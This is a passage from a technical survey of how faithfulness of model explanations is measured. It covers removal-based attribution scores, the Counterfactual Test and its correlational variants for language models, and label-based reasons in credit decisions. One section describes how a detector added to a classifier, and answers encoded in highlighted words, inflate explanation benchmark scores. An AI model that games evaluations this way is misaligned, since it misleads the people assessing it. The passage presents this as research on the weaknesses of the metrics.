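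They also proved that the choice matters even when the output is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 3. Setting each to zero separately changes the output by 2 and 3, so the second feature matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 to each changes the output by 1 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more. Setting a feature to zero measures its contribution to this output, while adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to it.

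### Separating the removal method from the ranking

Blücher and colleagues changed the score so that the choice of replacement would matter less, rather than looking for a perfect replacement. They ranked several attribution methods in 40 set-ups, combining five replacements, four patch sizes and two networks. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23, so anyone promoting a method could choose a set-up that favoured it.

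The researchers then measured how far each curve was from the curve for a random order of removal. If R is the area under the random curve, and M and L are the areas for removing the most and least important patches first, the combined score is

(R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

The score is L minus M, the area between the two ordered curves. If L is 0.70 and M is 0.30, the score is 0.40, and it stays 0.40 if a harsher replacement lowers both by 0.10. With this score, the 40 set-ups produced only seven rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking.

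The cancellation is exact only if strangeness lowers both curves equally. It may not, because removing one compact object changes a picture differently from removing scattered patches of background. Picard and colleagues tried more methods and replacements and found that the combined score didn't make the rankings fully consistent. The combined score also doesn't show whether an attribution is better at finding the most important features or the least important ones.

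Blücher and colleagues measured how much an attribution method gains by resembling the test. They used Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many sets of other features. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values calculated with the same replacement scored 0.47, and those calculated with the average colour scored 0.40. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the best method that didn't remove features, scored 0.35, so matching the test's replacement explains only part of the lead Shapley values had.

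### Correlated features

In tabular data, strange inputs often come from breaking a correlation between features. Suppose two sensors record whether a switch is on (1) or off (−1). The switch is on half the time, and the sensors always agree. A model's log-odds are 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the readings, so its predicted probability is 0.982 when the switch is on and 0.018 when it is off. Shuffling x₁ leaves about half the cases unchanged and makes the sensors disagree in the rest, which never happens in the original data.

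The table shows the effects of shuffling and refitting at a threshold of 0.5, assuming that the original probabilities are correct.

| Removal | Mean absolute shift in probability | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle x₁ | 0.43 | 50% |
| Shuffle x₂ | 0.05 | 0% |
| Shuffle both together as a pair | 0.48 | 50% |
| Refit without either one | 0 | 0% |
| Refit without both | 0.48 | 50% |

Either sensor appears not to matter when the model is refitted without that sensor alone, as with the duplicated temperature column in the bike-rental model. Shuffling makes x₁ look more than eight times as important as x₂, but a model with log-odds of x₁ + 3x₂ would make identical predictions on all the real data and reverse the ranking. Both models fit the data equally well, so the ranking may depend on the training settings, as with Hase and colleagues' mask symbol. Shuffling the readings as a pair avoids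 impossible combinations but gives only one score for both.

The example illustrates Dorador's defence of ordinary shuffling as a measure of reliance. If the first sensor fails and reads "off" while the switch is on, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.12. If the second fails, it falls only to 0.88. Shuffling reveals this difference, but refitting doesn't. The defence is convincing for checking how a deployed model would respond to a faulty input, but not for deciding which sensor is more informative, since the two are equally informative.

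Dorador also replaces repeated random shuffles with one fixed rearrangement that moves every value halfway through the sorted list. Here that would reverse every reading and double the shifts to 0.86 and 0.10, but the ranking would stay the same. For auditors who do want to account for correlations, Dorador proposes a second measure that traces how a change in one feature spreads to related ones. This measure can reveal a model's indirect reliance on race or gender.

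### Higher scores without better explanations

A developer can change how a fixed model behaves on strange inputs just to get better scores, because that behaviour hardly affects the model's ordinary predictions. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by adding a detector to a text classifier. The detector recognises whether an input is a complete text, only the words that an explanation highlights, or the text without those words.

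The system returns the classifier's usual probabilities for complete texts, so the predictions and explanations don't change. It gives the predicted class a probability of 1 when the input is only the highlighted words, and 0 when the input is the text without them. If the detector makes no mistakes, comprehensiveness and sufficiency reach their best possible values given the original probability.

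The table shows comprehensiveness for explanations that highlight 10% of the words.

| Explanation | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, even random words scored higher than any real explanation did without it. Using label-based scores doesn't prevent this, because the system also changes the label when the highlighted words are missing. Training on masked inputs doesn't prevent it either, since a developer could add the same detector to a mask-trained model.

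One response is to evaluate the explanations with a separate model. EVAL-X trains an evaluator on randomly masked texts, then measures its accuracy and ROC AUC when it is given only the highlighted words. A detector in the original classifier can't affect this evaluator, but an explanation can still encode the answer, for instance by highlighting a full stop for one class and a comma for the other. EVAL-X was designed to catch such encoding, but Hsia and colleagues found two encoding schemes that got the best possible scores. The evaluator is also a different model from the one the explanation describes.

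Comparing attributions only on the same unmodified model rules out the detector, but researchers can still optimise the attributions for the score. Hase and colleagues found that a random search over selections of words beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, when each method could run the model about 1,000 times. On a fixed model, a better score means the search found words with a larger effect on the output, so this isn't necessarily cheating. But it is still unclear whether that effect comes from the words' meaning or from the strangeness of the input, so Hase and colleagues recommend such searches only for mask-trained models.

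Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce attributions with the best possible insertion or deletion area, leaving the original model unchanged. The attributions also did well on some tests that the training hadn't targeted, including one that checks whether randomising the model's weights changes the attributions.

Møller and colleagues prove that the feature order with the best area also gives the best feature set of every size, if each best set contains the next smaller one. That condition can fail when features interact. Suppose feature A alone gives a probability of 0.4, while B and C give 0.9 together but nothing separately. The best single feature is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can give the best set at both sizes.

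## Label changes and probability shifts in tests of language models' explanations

Language models can also explain their answers in words. A written explanation doesn't rank the features of the input, so researchers can't remove features in order and plot a curve. Instead, they insert a word into the input, see whether the model's answer changes, and check whether the new explanation mentions the word. If the word changed the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete.

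### The Counterfactual Test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure as the Counterfactual Test. In one example, a model reads about a man in a black suit and decides whether the text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards the sentence "A tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral", but changes its answer to "contradiction" when the researchers add "blue" before "suit" in that sentence. Its explanation for the new answer, "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

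The test considers only insertions that change the predicted label:

Counterfactual Test score = label-changing words that the explanation mentions / all label-changing words

Atanasova and colleagues reported the share of texts with at least one failure, which depends on how thoroughly one searches for words to insert. They tried 16 insertions per text. When they inserted random adjectives and adverbs, one of their models changed its answer for 39% of a set of sentence pairs, and 23% of all pairs had failures. When they used a network trained to suggest influential words, these figures were 57% and 26%. The two searches together found failures in 35% of pairs. The researchers therefore warn that the test doesn't measure the overall rate of unfaithful explanations.

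Others object that such tests compare a model's outputs only with one another. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2024) calls them tests of self-consistency and proposes a graded measure that compares how the input contributes to the answer with how it contributes to the explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, reply that an insertion that changes the output still shows that the model's reasoning depends on the inserted word.

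### From label changes to correlations

Siegel and colleagues had two objections of their own. First, a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, which mentions every inserted word but doesn't show which ones mattered. Second, the test counts a word that raises a class's probability from 49% to 51%, but not one that raises it from 1% to 49%.

Their Correlational Counterfactual Test, or CCT, addresses both. It measures the effect of each insertion as the total variation distance between the class probabilities before and after, then correlates these shifts with whether the explanation mentions the word:

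CCT = (mean shift for mentioned words − mean shift for unmentioned words) / (standard deviation of all shifts) · √(m(1 − m))

Here m is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. A high score requires explanations to mention influential words and leave out the others.

The next table shows two insertions from a later paper by the same group. In the first, a teacher is warning her students in a museum, and the model predicts whether she is trying to have her class "exultantly" enjoy the trip. In the second, a man is sweeping the ground near a "greyish" building, and the model predicts whether he is outdoors. The probabilities are in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

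| Inserted word | Before | After | Shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exultantly | 0, 1.000, 0 | 0, 0.028, 0.972 | ½(0 + 0.972 + 0.972) = 0.97 | Yes |
| greyish | 0.002, 0.998, 0 | 0.938, 0.061, 0 | ½(0.936 + 0.937 + 0) = 0.94 | No |

Both words change the label and the explanations mention one of them, so the Counterfactual Test score is 1/2. The CCT is 1, but only because two points always lie on a straight line. It would have been −1 if the explanations had mentioned "greyish" instead of "exultantly", so the correlation is informative only over many insertions.

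Nine insertions from the 2024 paper, all tested on the model Llama 2 70B, give a more useful example.

| Inserted word | Shift | Label changed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| takeout | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| joyous | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| gloriously | 0.21 | No | Yes |
| corrupt | 0.07 | No | No |
| badly | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| prominent | 0.02 | No | No |
| shaky | 0.02 | No | No |
| deliriously | 0.01 | No | No |
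| wholesome | 0.00 | No | No |

The Counterfactual Test score is 2/2 = 1. The average shift is 0.46 for mentioned words and 0.02 for the rest, which gives a CCT of 0.67. The CCT is lower than 1 partly because the explanation mentions "badly", which had almost no effect. If the explanations had repeated the whole input, the Counterfactual Test score would still be 1, but the correlation would be undefined because the mentions wouldn't vary. Researchers count an undefined correlation as zero.

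The two tests can give conflicting results for whole datasets. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on pairs of sentences (e-SNLI), common-sense questions with five options (ECQA), and pairs in which one sentence violates common sense (ComVE). In the results below, the model explained each answer after giving it.

| Dataset | Counterfactual Test score | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.76 | 0.08 |
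| e-SNLI | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| ComVE | 0.30 | 0.17 |

ECQA explanations rank best on the first test and worst on the second. They tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not these affected the answer. The pattern was similar when the researchers used a different measure of distance between probabilities or a rank correlation.

### How much of the improvement comes from probabilities?

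The CCT differs from the Counterfactual Test in two ways, since it uses probabilities and also takes account of insertions that don't matter. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a follow-up published at the ICLR conference in 2026, separated the two changes. They introduced the phi-CCT, which replaces the probability shift with a yes-or-no record of whether the label changed:

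phi-CCT = correlation between "the label changed" and "the explanation mentions the word"

For the nine words above, the phi-CCT is 0.60, compared with a CCT of 0.67. Most of the difference comes from "gloriously", which shifted the probabilities moderately without changing the label.

The follow-up covered 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. The researchers varied whether a model explained its answer before or after giving it, and asked some models for explanations of different lengths. Across these settings, a linear fit on the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT (R² = 0.92), compared with 9% for the original Counterfactual Test (R² = 0.09). Most of the difference between the two earlier tests therefore came from using correlation, not from using probabilities.

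This shows that researchers comparing models or prompts can usually get results similar to the CCT's from labels alone. It doesn't prove that either correlation measures faithfulness correctly, because the comparison has no independent record of which explanations were faithful.

The two scores agree because most random insertions hardly change the probabilities. For one large model, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer on ComVE. Models that reason before answering also tend to give one answer a very high probability, because their explanation already determines the answer, so intermediate shifts are rare. If every shift is close to 0 or 1, and the large ones change the label, the probability shift and the label change are almost the same variable.

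R² was 0.94 among models not trained to follow instructions and 0.92 among those that were, so this training isn't the main reason for the agreement, although it often makes models more confident too.

### Where probabilities could still help

Probabilities are useful for examining individual cases because they distinguish a borderline answer that a word barely changed from a confident answer that the word reversed. Siegel and colleagues recommend them for this purpose, although they consider the phi-CCT good enough for scores averaged over a dataset.

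Probabilities could also help when label changes are scarce. If 1.4% of insertions change the answer, a test with 500 insertions will produce about seven label changes, too few for a reliable phi-CCT. Probability shifts would add information if many of the other 493 insertions had moderate effects, but not if their effects were close to zero. Scarce label changes could become a bigger problem with stronger models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that tests which deliberately bias a model, then check whether it reports the bias, don't scale to frontier models because these are harder to influence.

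Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, provide the clearest evidence for graded scores. They edited language models so that two versions would give the same answer for different reasons. For example, both versions answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but one was edited to give Berlin as the capital and the other London. An explanation that fits one version is unfaithful to the other. A faithfulness metric passes the test if it gives the right explanation a strictly higher score.

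The study compared yes-or-no and graded versions of four scores on four tasks. Each score measures how altering the model's written reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or adding mistakes, affects the answer. The yes-or-no versions succeeded in 0.4% to 28% of pairs and the graded versions in 43% to 82%. The Counterfactual Test, run separately, never succeeded.

As in Chan and colleagues' experiment, a tie counts as a failure, which exaggerates the advantage of graded scores. If a tie counted as half a success, a yes-or-no score's success rate could rise from w to at most (1 + w)/2. The graded version would still be better in at least seven of the 16 comparisons, while the results of the other nine would depend on the number of ties. In the comparison most favourable to the graded version, it succeeded 82% of the time, and the yes-or-no version could reach at most 50.4%.

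This result is consistent with the high R² in the follow-up. Zaman and Srivastava compare two explanations of a single answer, and a yes-or-no score often can't distinguish between them. Siegel and colleagues combine thousands of insertions into one correlation, so the loss of detail in each case matters less.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the tests to images by removing an object from a photograph. It compares explanations written after the answer with reasoning written before it, averaging the results over eight models.

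| Dataset | Explanation | Label-based score | Probability-based correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (questions about images) | After the answer | 0.951 | 0.303 |
| A-OKVQA | Before the answer | 0.930 | 0.200 |
| SNLI-VE (statements about images) | After the answer | 0.949 | 0.264 |
| SNLI-VE | Before the answer | 0.895 | 0.129 |

The correlation separates the two kinds of explanation more clearly, but the label-based score is at a disadvantage because it counts a case as a failure only if the answer changes and neither explanation, for the original or the edited image, mentions the object. In a check on 500 images with one model that answered before explaining, removing an object changed only 9.4% of answers, so explanations that never mentioned the object would still have scored 0.906.

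The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement comes from probabilities or from correlation, but the same check suggests that probabilities may add little. The average probability shift was 0.096, almost equal to the share of changed answers. In the three other conditions, which included editing the image without removing anything, the two numbers also differed by less than 0.002. Shifts that were mostly close to 0 or 1 would produce this match, though other distributions could have the same averages.

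Label changes and probability shifts can both understate the importance of redundant features. If an inserted word only adds a second good reason for an answer the model already gives confidently, the CCT and phi-CCT both score it as unimportant, although an explanation that mentions it may be faithful. Log-odds might show some of the word's effect, since they can still rise noticeably when the probability is already close to 1.

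### Access to token probabilities

Developers of closed models don't always show users the probabilities of tokens, the words or word fragments a language model produces. Even with an open model, researchers have to match each answer to its tokens and, if the model writes an explanation first, find where the answer begins.

When an answer consists of several tokens, the image study multiplies their probabilities. For example, if "living" has a probability of 0.30 and "room" has a probability of 0.90 after it, "living room" has a probability of 0.27. The researchers then divide each product by the total for all the permitted answers so that the probabilities add up to 1. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities because they involve more multiplications, but the options are the same before and after each edit.

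If the probabilities aren't available, one can estimate them by asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers, but this is expensive. In the follow-up by Siegel and colleagues, each of the seven closed models needed about 1 billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens to respond once to every prompt. Twenty responses per prompt would require about 2 billion output tokens per model.

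Sampling also creates apparent shifts. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with equal probability before and after an insertion. With 20 samples each time, the estimated probabilities would differ by about 0.13 on average. The error is smaller when the model strongly favors one answer.

When a model reasons before answering, the token probability of its answer can differ from how often it gives that answer across sampled responses. After writing one explanation, the model may give its answer a probability of 0.99, but if it started again it might write a different explanation and reach another answer. Sampling whole responses includes this variation, which token probabilities taken after a single explanation leave out.

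### When insertions rarely matter

Correlation has a weakness of its own, because it depends on how often the inserted words matter. Let k be the number of insertions that change the label divided by the number that don't. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of other words that they mention. Then

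phi-CCT = √k · (TPR − FPR) / √((k · TPR + FPR) · (k · (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR))

The Counterfactual Test score is just TPR. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical styles of explanation.

| Style | TPR | FPR | phi-CCT if 50% of insertions change the label | phi-CCT if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Concise | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The detailed style scores higher than the concise style when half the insertions matter, but lower when few do. Each style mentions the same proportions of important and unimportant words in both columns, so the ranking reverses only because the insertions differ. When label changes are rare, most of the inserted words didn't matter, and mentioning them lowers the correlation sharply. The CCT has the same weakness. In the follow-up, both correlations were higher for concise explanations from the model Qwen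 2.5 72B.

Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed F-AUROC (Faithfulness-AUROC). It treats a mention of a word as a prediction that the word changed the label, then measures how well these predictions separate words that changed the label from words that didn't. They ask for explanations of five different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot TPR against FPR for each to get several points on the ROC curve. They add the points for mentioning nothing (0, 0) and mentioning everything (1, 1), draw the upper boundary around all the points, and calculate the area below it.

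If the two styles in the table came from the same model, the boundary would run from (0, 0) through (0.05, 0.50) and (0.20, 0.80) to (1, 1). The area under it would be 0.0125 + 0.0975 + 0.72 = 0.83. The area doesn't depend on how often insertions change the label, although TPR is hard to estimate when such changes are rare. A model whose mentions of words are unrelated to the words' effects scores 0.5 on a large enough dataset.

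F-AUROC doesn't use probabilities from the model being tested, so Siegel and colleagues could calculate it for closed models. The objection about a change from 49% to 51% still applies. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. F-AUROC was also more strongly associated with accuracy on the original tasks than the other scores were, which the researchers consider a possible sign that it is less noisy. But accuracy isn't an independent measure of faithfulness. They point out that on common-sense tasks, a capable model may give the right reasons only because its training taught it to write explanations that people find plausible.

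Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used label changes to train models as well as to test them. A model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an inserted word that changed its answer or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Training raised the phi-CCT from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a question set not used in training. Training on random words carried over weakly or not at all to phrases stating a user's opinion, and vice versa.

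How often a model receives this reward also depends on the share of insertions that change the answer. If only 1.4% of them did, a model that never mentioned any inserted word would receive the reward 98.6% of the time, even though its phi-CCT would count as zero.

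## When a changed decision is the right thing to count

Counting label changes can be justified even when they are a poor proxy for shifts in predicted probability. If a bank only grants or refuses loans, a refused applicant gets the same result whether the model put the risk of default at 24% or 60%. A feature that never changes a label therefore has no effect on any applicant's outcome, and a measure that ranks it highly is misleading.

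Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make this case with a small example. Three features are each 0 or 1, and the system acts if the following score is at least 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

When all three features are 1, the score is 22. Averaging each feature's effect over different sets of the others gives Shapley values of 10 for A₃ and 6 each for A₁ and A₂. Yet A₃ never affects the decision, because the score reaches 1 whenever A₁ or A₂ is present, and A₃ adds nothing without them.

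Calculating Shapley values from the decision instead of the score gives A₃ a value of 0 and A₁ and A₂ 0.5 each. But a system that acts only when A₁ and A₂ are both present gets the same values, even though reversing its decision requires removing only one of them, while the first system requires removing both. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore prefer counterfactual explanations. Each is a set of features whose removal changes the decision, when removing only part of the set would not. The first system has one such explanation, {A₁, A₂}, and the second has two, {A₁} and {A₂}.

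### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that the threshold stays fixed. If the threshold in the first system rises from 1 to 5, removing A₃ lowers the score to 2 and reverses the decision, while removing either of the other features leaves the score at 11. A₃, which never affected the decision at the old threshold, is now the only feature that can reverse it by itself. Its large Shapley value indicated that this could happen, but a count of changed decisions at the old threshold did not.

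In a case study with real loan data, Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a lender that refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 23%. One applicant would have qualified with either an average loan amount or an average income. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both. The researchers see this as an advantage of counterfactual explanations, which reflect the change, while the Shapley values for the decision were 0.5 each at both thresholds. But a small change in the threshold can therefore make a counterfactual explanation wrong. In another case study, a firm targets the 1% of Facebook users most likely to be over 50, so the threshold depends on everyone else's scores.

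People may also see the score. According to Federal Reserve guidance, a US lender that bases a refusal on a credit report must tell the applicant the credit score it used, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the notification rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, states that listing these factors does not satisfy the separate duty to give reasons for a refusal.

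Scores can also feed into later steps. A shop might multiply a customer's probability of buying by the expected profit from a purchase. Suppose a purchase is expected to bring in $100 of profit and a promotion costs $25. If removing a feature lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.20, the expected profit falls from $30 to $20 and the promotion is no longer worth sending. The predicted label at a threshold of 0.5 is "won't buy" in both cases. Fernández-Loría and colleagues would reply that we should count the system's final decisions, not the classifier's labels. That works if we can rerun the whole system, but it is much harder when a lender sends borderline applications to a loan officer, a practice the CFPB's interpretation also covers.

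Finally, several small shifts can together reverse a decision. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained three kinds of model on three lending datasets and worked out which changes would get each refused applicant approved. Depending on the model and dataset, between 6.6% and 37.0% of refused applicants needed to change at least two features. Counting only the decisions that a single change reverses would give every feature a score of zero for these people.

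Searching for sets of features solves this problem, but 12 features form 4,095 possible sets. To find explanations of the decision efficiently, the search algorithm of Fernández-Loría and colleagues relies on the predicted scores to choose which sets to try first.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, or tell them of their right to receive these. According to the CFPB, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. Lenders may choose how to select the reasons, within limits. One accepted method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Another uses the average for all applicants.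 Both methods measure gaps in the score, not whether a change would reverse the decision.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega) gives an example in which the method matters. A short credit history and high utilization (the share of available credit in use) add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Suppose also that the applicant's log-odds are 3.5 above the threshold for refusal.

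| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone | Position relative to threshold afterwards | Refusal reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0.5 below | Yes |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | 0.5 below | Yes |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 0.5 above | No |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 above | No |

Shapley values split the joint effect of 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Correcting both would reverse the refusal, but correcting only one would not. If the utilization figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

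The Shapley ranking differs because it divides the joint effect, not because it uses log-odds. The third column also uses log-odds, and it puts the right two factors first. It remains informative at other distances from the threshold. For an applicant 2 above the threshold, any one of the four corrections would reverse the refusal, and for one 4.5 above it, none would. Counting reversals would rank all four factors equally in both cases.

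Single corrections can also fail. If the penalty of 4 applied when either the history or the utilization was poor, and both were poor, correcting only one would change nothing, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that the effects of single corrections can't simply replace Shapley values.

Cheon and colleagues measure reversals with a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. They tested it with a logistic regression on a dataset of home-equity credit applications. Of the refused applicants, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing one feature. Notices listing the top four features according to SHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, named at least one such feature for 22.7% of refused applicants, and notices based on LIME did so for 7.3%. SHAP therefore named a useful feature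 for about 55% of the people who had one, and LIME for about 18%.

A change that reverses the decision can still be bad advice. In a related experiment, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who would have been approved only if that income had fallen by at least 581. The responsiveness score is also zero for any feature that people can't change, such as age, so a notice based on it would leave out age even if age was the main reason for the refusal. That omission conflicts with one purpose of the law, which is to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which lists short residence in an area among the reasons consumers would benefit from knowing, even though an applicant can't correct it immediately.

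### Why criteria for explanations disagree

Shanklin and colleagues trace disagreements between faithfulness criteria to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, both average the fall in the model's score, but over different altered inputs. Infidelity, another of the eight, penalizes the squared difference between the change an attribution predicts and the change that occurs.

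The researchers construct a four-feature model for which one of three attributions scores best on comprehensiveness, another on sufficiency and the third on infidelity. They argue that such conflicts are usually not measurement errors. A list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it, and different criteria test each claim.

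None of the eight criteria counts changed labels, but the framework could include such a count by setting the assessment to 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. The dispute between labels and probabilities is then mainly about the assessment rule. In the credit case, Shanklin and colleagues examine only the choice of comparisons and leave the justification of the assessment rule and the method of combining to future work, so their framework doesn't settle the dispute.

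They favor comparisons with an approved applicant close to the threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. Comparing this way takes the decision into account without counting reversals.

The main reason can still depend on which approved applicants we use for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. The delinquency was the applicant's largest disadvantage compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, but credit use was the largest compared with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

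Counting reversals still requires choosing replacement values for the features, and the explanations can depend on that choice. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced features with their averages, they found six counterfactual explanations for the refusal of one $28,000 loan, including the size of the loan. When they used values expected for similar approved applicants, the only explanation was low income.

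Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish the reasons for a score from evidence about default. If learning an applicant's use of credit raises the estimated risk of default from 10% to 20%, the log-odds rise by log(2.25) = 0.81. This increase measures what the information adds once the rest of the record is known. It isn't a reason for refusal in the legal sense, because the refusal notice has to explain the lender's score.

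### Counting decisions over a range of thresholds

The mean absolute shift in predicted probability equals the share of labels that change, averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If removing a feature changes a probability from p to q, the label changes at every threshold between p and q and at no others. Those thresholds make up a fraction |p − q| of the range.

An analyst who knows roughly where the threshold will be can average over a narrower range of thresholds. For the hospital patient whose predicted probability falls from 0.69 to 0.57 when age is removed, the label changes at thresholds between those values. If the hospital will choose a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, the label changes across 45% of that range.

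Considering how bad each kind of error is can narrow the range of thresholds. Cook explains that if missing a case is t times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for a well-calibrated model is 1/(1 + t). For example, a suggested threshold of 7.5% for prescribing statins implies that missing a case is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to interpret performance scores in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They assign a penalty of c to each false alarm and 1 − c to each missed case, and set the threshold at c. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 depends only on the penalty at c = 0.5. The Brier score is proportional to the average penalty over all values of c from 0 to 1, while log loss gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. Someone who judges a feature by log loss is therefore also judging decisions,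 but over many values of c instead of one.

Many of those costs may be irrelevant, which is why Assel and colleagues prefer net benefit. For n cases and a threshold t,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. A decision curve plots this over the thresholds that people might reasonably use. In Assel and colleagues' example of two tests for a dangerous but curable disease, the more sensitive test is better at thresholds of 5% and 10%, the two are equal at 20%, and the other test is better above that. To measure a feature's importance, one can plot the curve with and without the feature and look at the gap.

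*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) summarizes the curve by the area under it. Flores and colleagues object that an average of net benefits has no clear meaning, and instead average the loss from errors over the plausible range. They replace each prediction outside the range with the nearest endpoint, calculate the Brier score, and subtract a term that doesn't depend on the model. The two averages differ little at low thresholds, because averaging net benefit gives the loss at threshold c a relative weight of 1/(1 − c), which rises only from 1.05 at 5% to 1.25 at 20%.

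Flores and colleagues applied their version to tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Recommended risk thresholds for prescribing it range from 1.66% to 3%. Adding breast density to a logistic regression raised ROC AUC from 0.601 to 0.606 but didn't change the Brier score or log loss at the precision reported, either over all thresholds or within the recommended range. Training a tree-based model to focus on a 2% threshold worsened its Brier score over all thresholds from 0.0263 to 0.0415 but improved its score within the recommended range from 0.000662 to 0.000545.

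### Matching the measure to the use

| Use | Main measure | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting features | Rise in log loss or Brier score after refitting | Change in net benefit over plausible thresholds |
| Auditing reliance on a protected attribute | Shift in probability or log-odds in the fixed model | Number of decisions changed, by group |
| Grading an explanation of a prediction | Comprehensiveness or AOPC | Share of features removed before the label changes |
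| Explaining one decision | Smallest sets of changes that reverse it | Distance from the threshold |

Net benefit is also worth reporting when selecting features because, as Cook warns, a real improvement in a model's fit may be too small to affect decisions. The table assumes that each decision is independent, but if a hospital has a limited number of intensive care beds, whether one patient gets a bed depends on the other patients' scores. Flores and colleagues recommend ROC AUC when the number of places varies, and precision or recall among the top-ranked cases when it is fixed.

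An audit needs to measure changes in both decisions and predicted probabilities because they describe different harms. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.2 to every woman's log-odds of default, and the lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above 23%. Sex changes the decision only for women whose predicted risk would otherwise be between 19.7% and 23%. If no applicant falls in that range, the count of changed decisions is zero, even though the model raises every woman's predicted risk. The increase would affect all of them if the lender began setting interest rates by predicted risk. Neither measure includes indirect reliance on sex through correlated features.

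How to test an explanation depends on what it is meant to explain. An attribution for a predicted probability can be accurate even if changing its top features doesn't change the label. But an explanation of why a lender refused an application should also help identify what would have led to approval, so label changes are a fair test of it.

For a single decision, sets of changes that would reverse it are more useful than a ranked list of features. The applicant in the credit example could learn that it would have been enough to correct the credit history alone, the utilization alone, or the missed payments and the inquiries together. When giving advice, the lender could leave out changes that the applicant can't make, but it couldn't leave them out when stating the principal reasons for the refusal.
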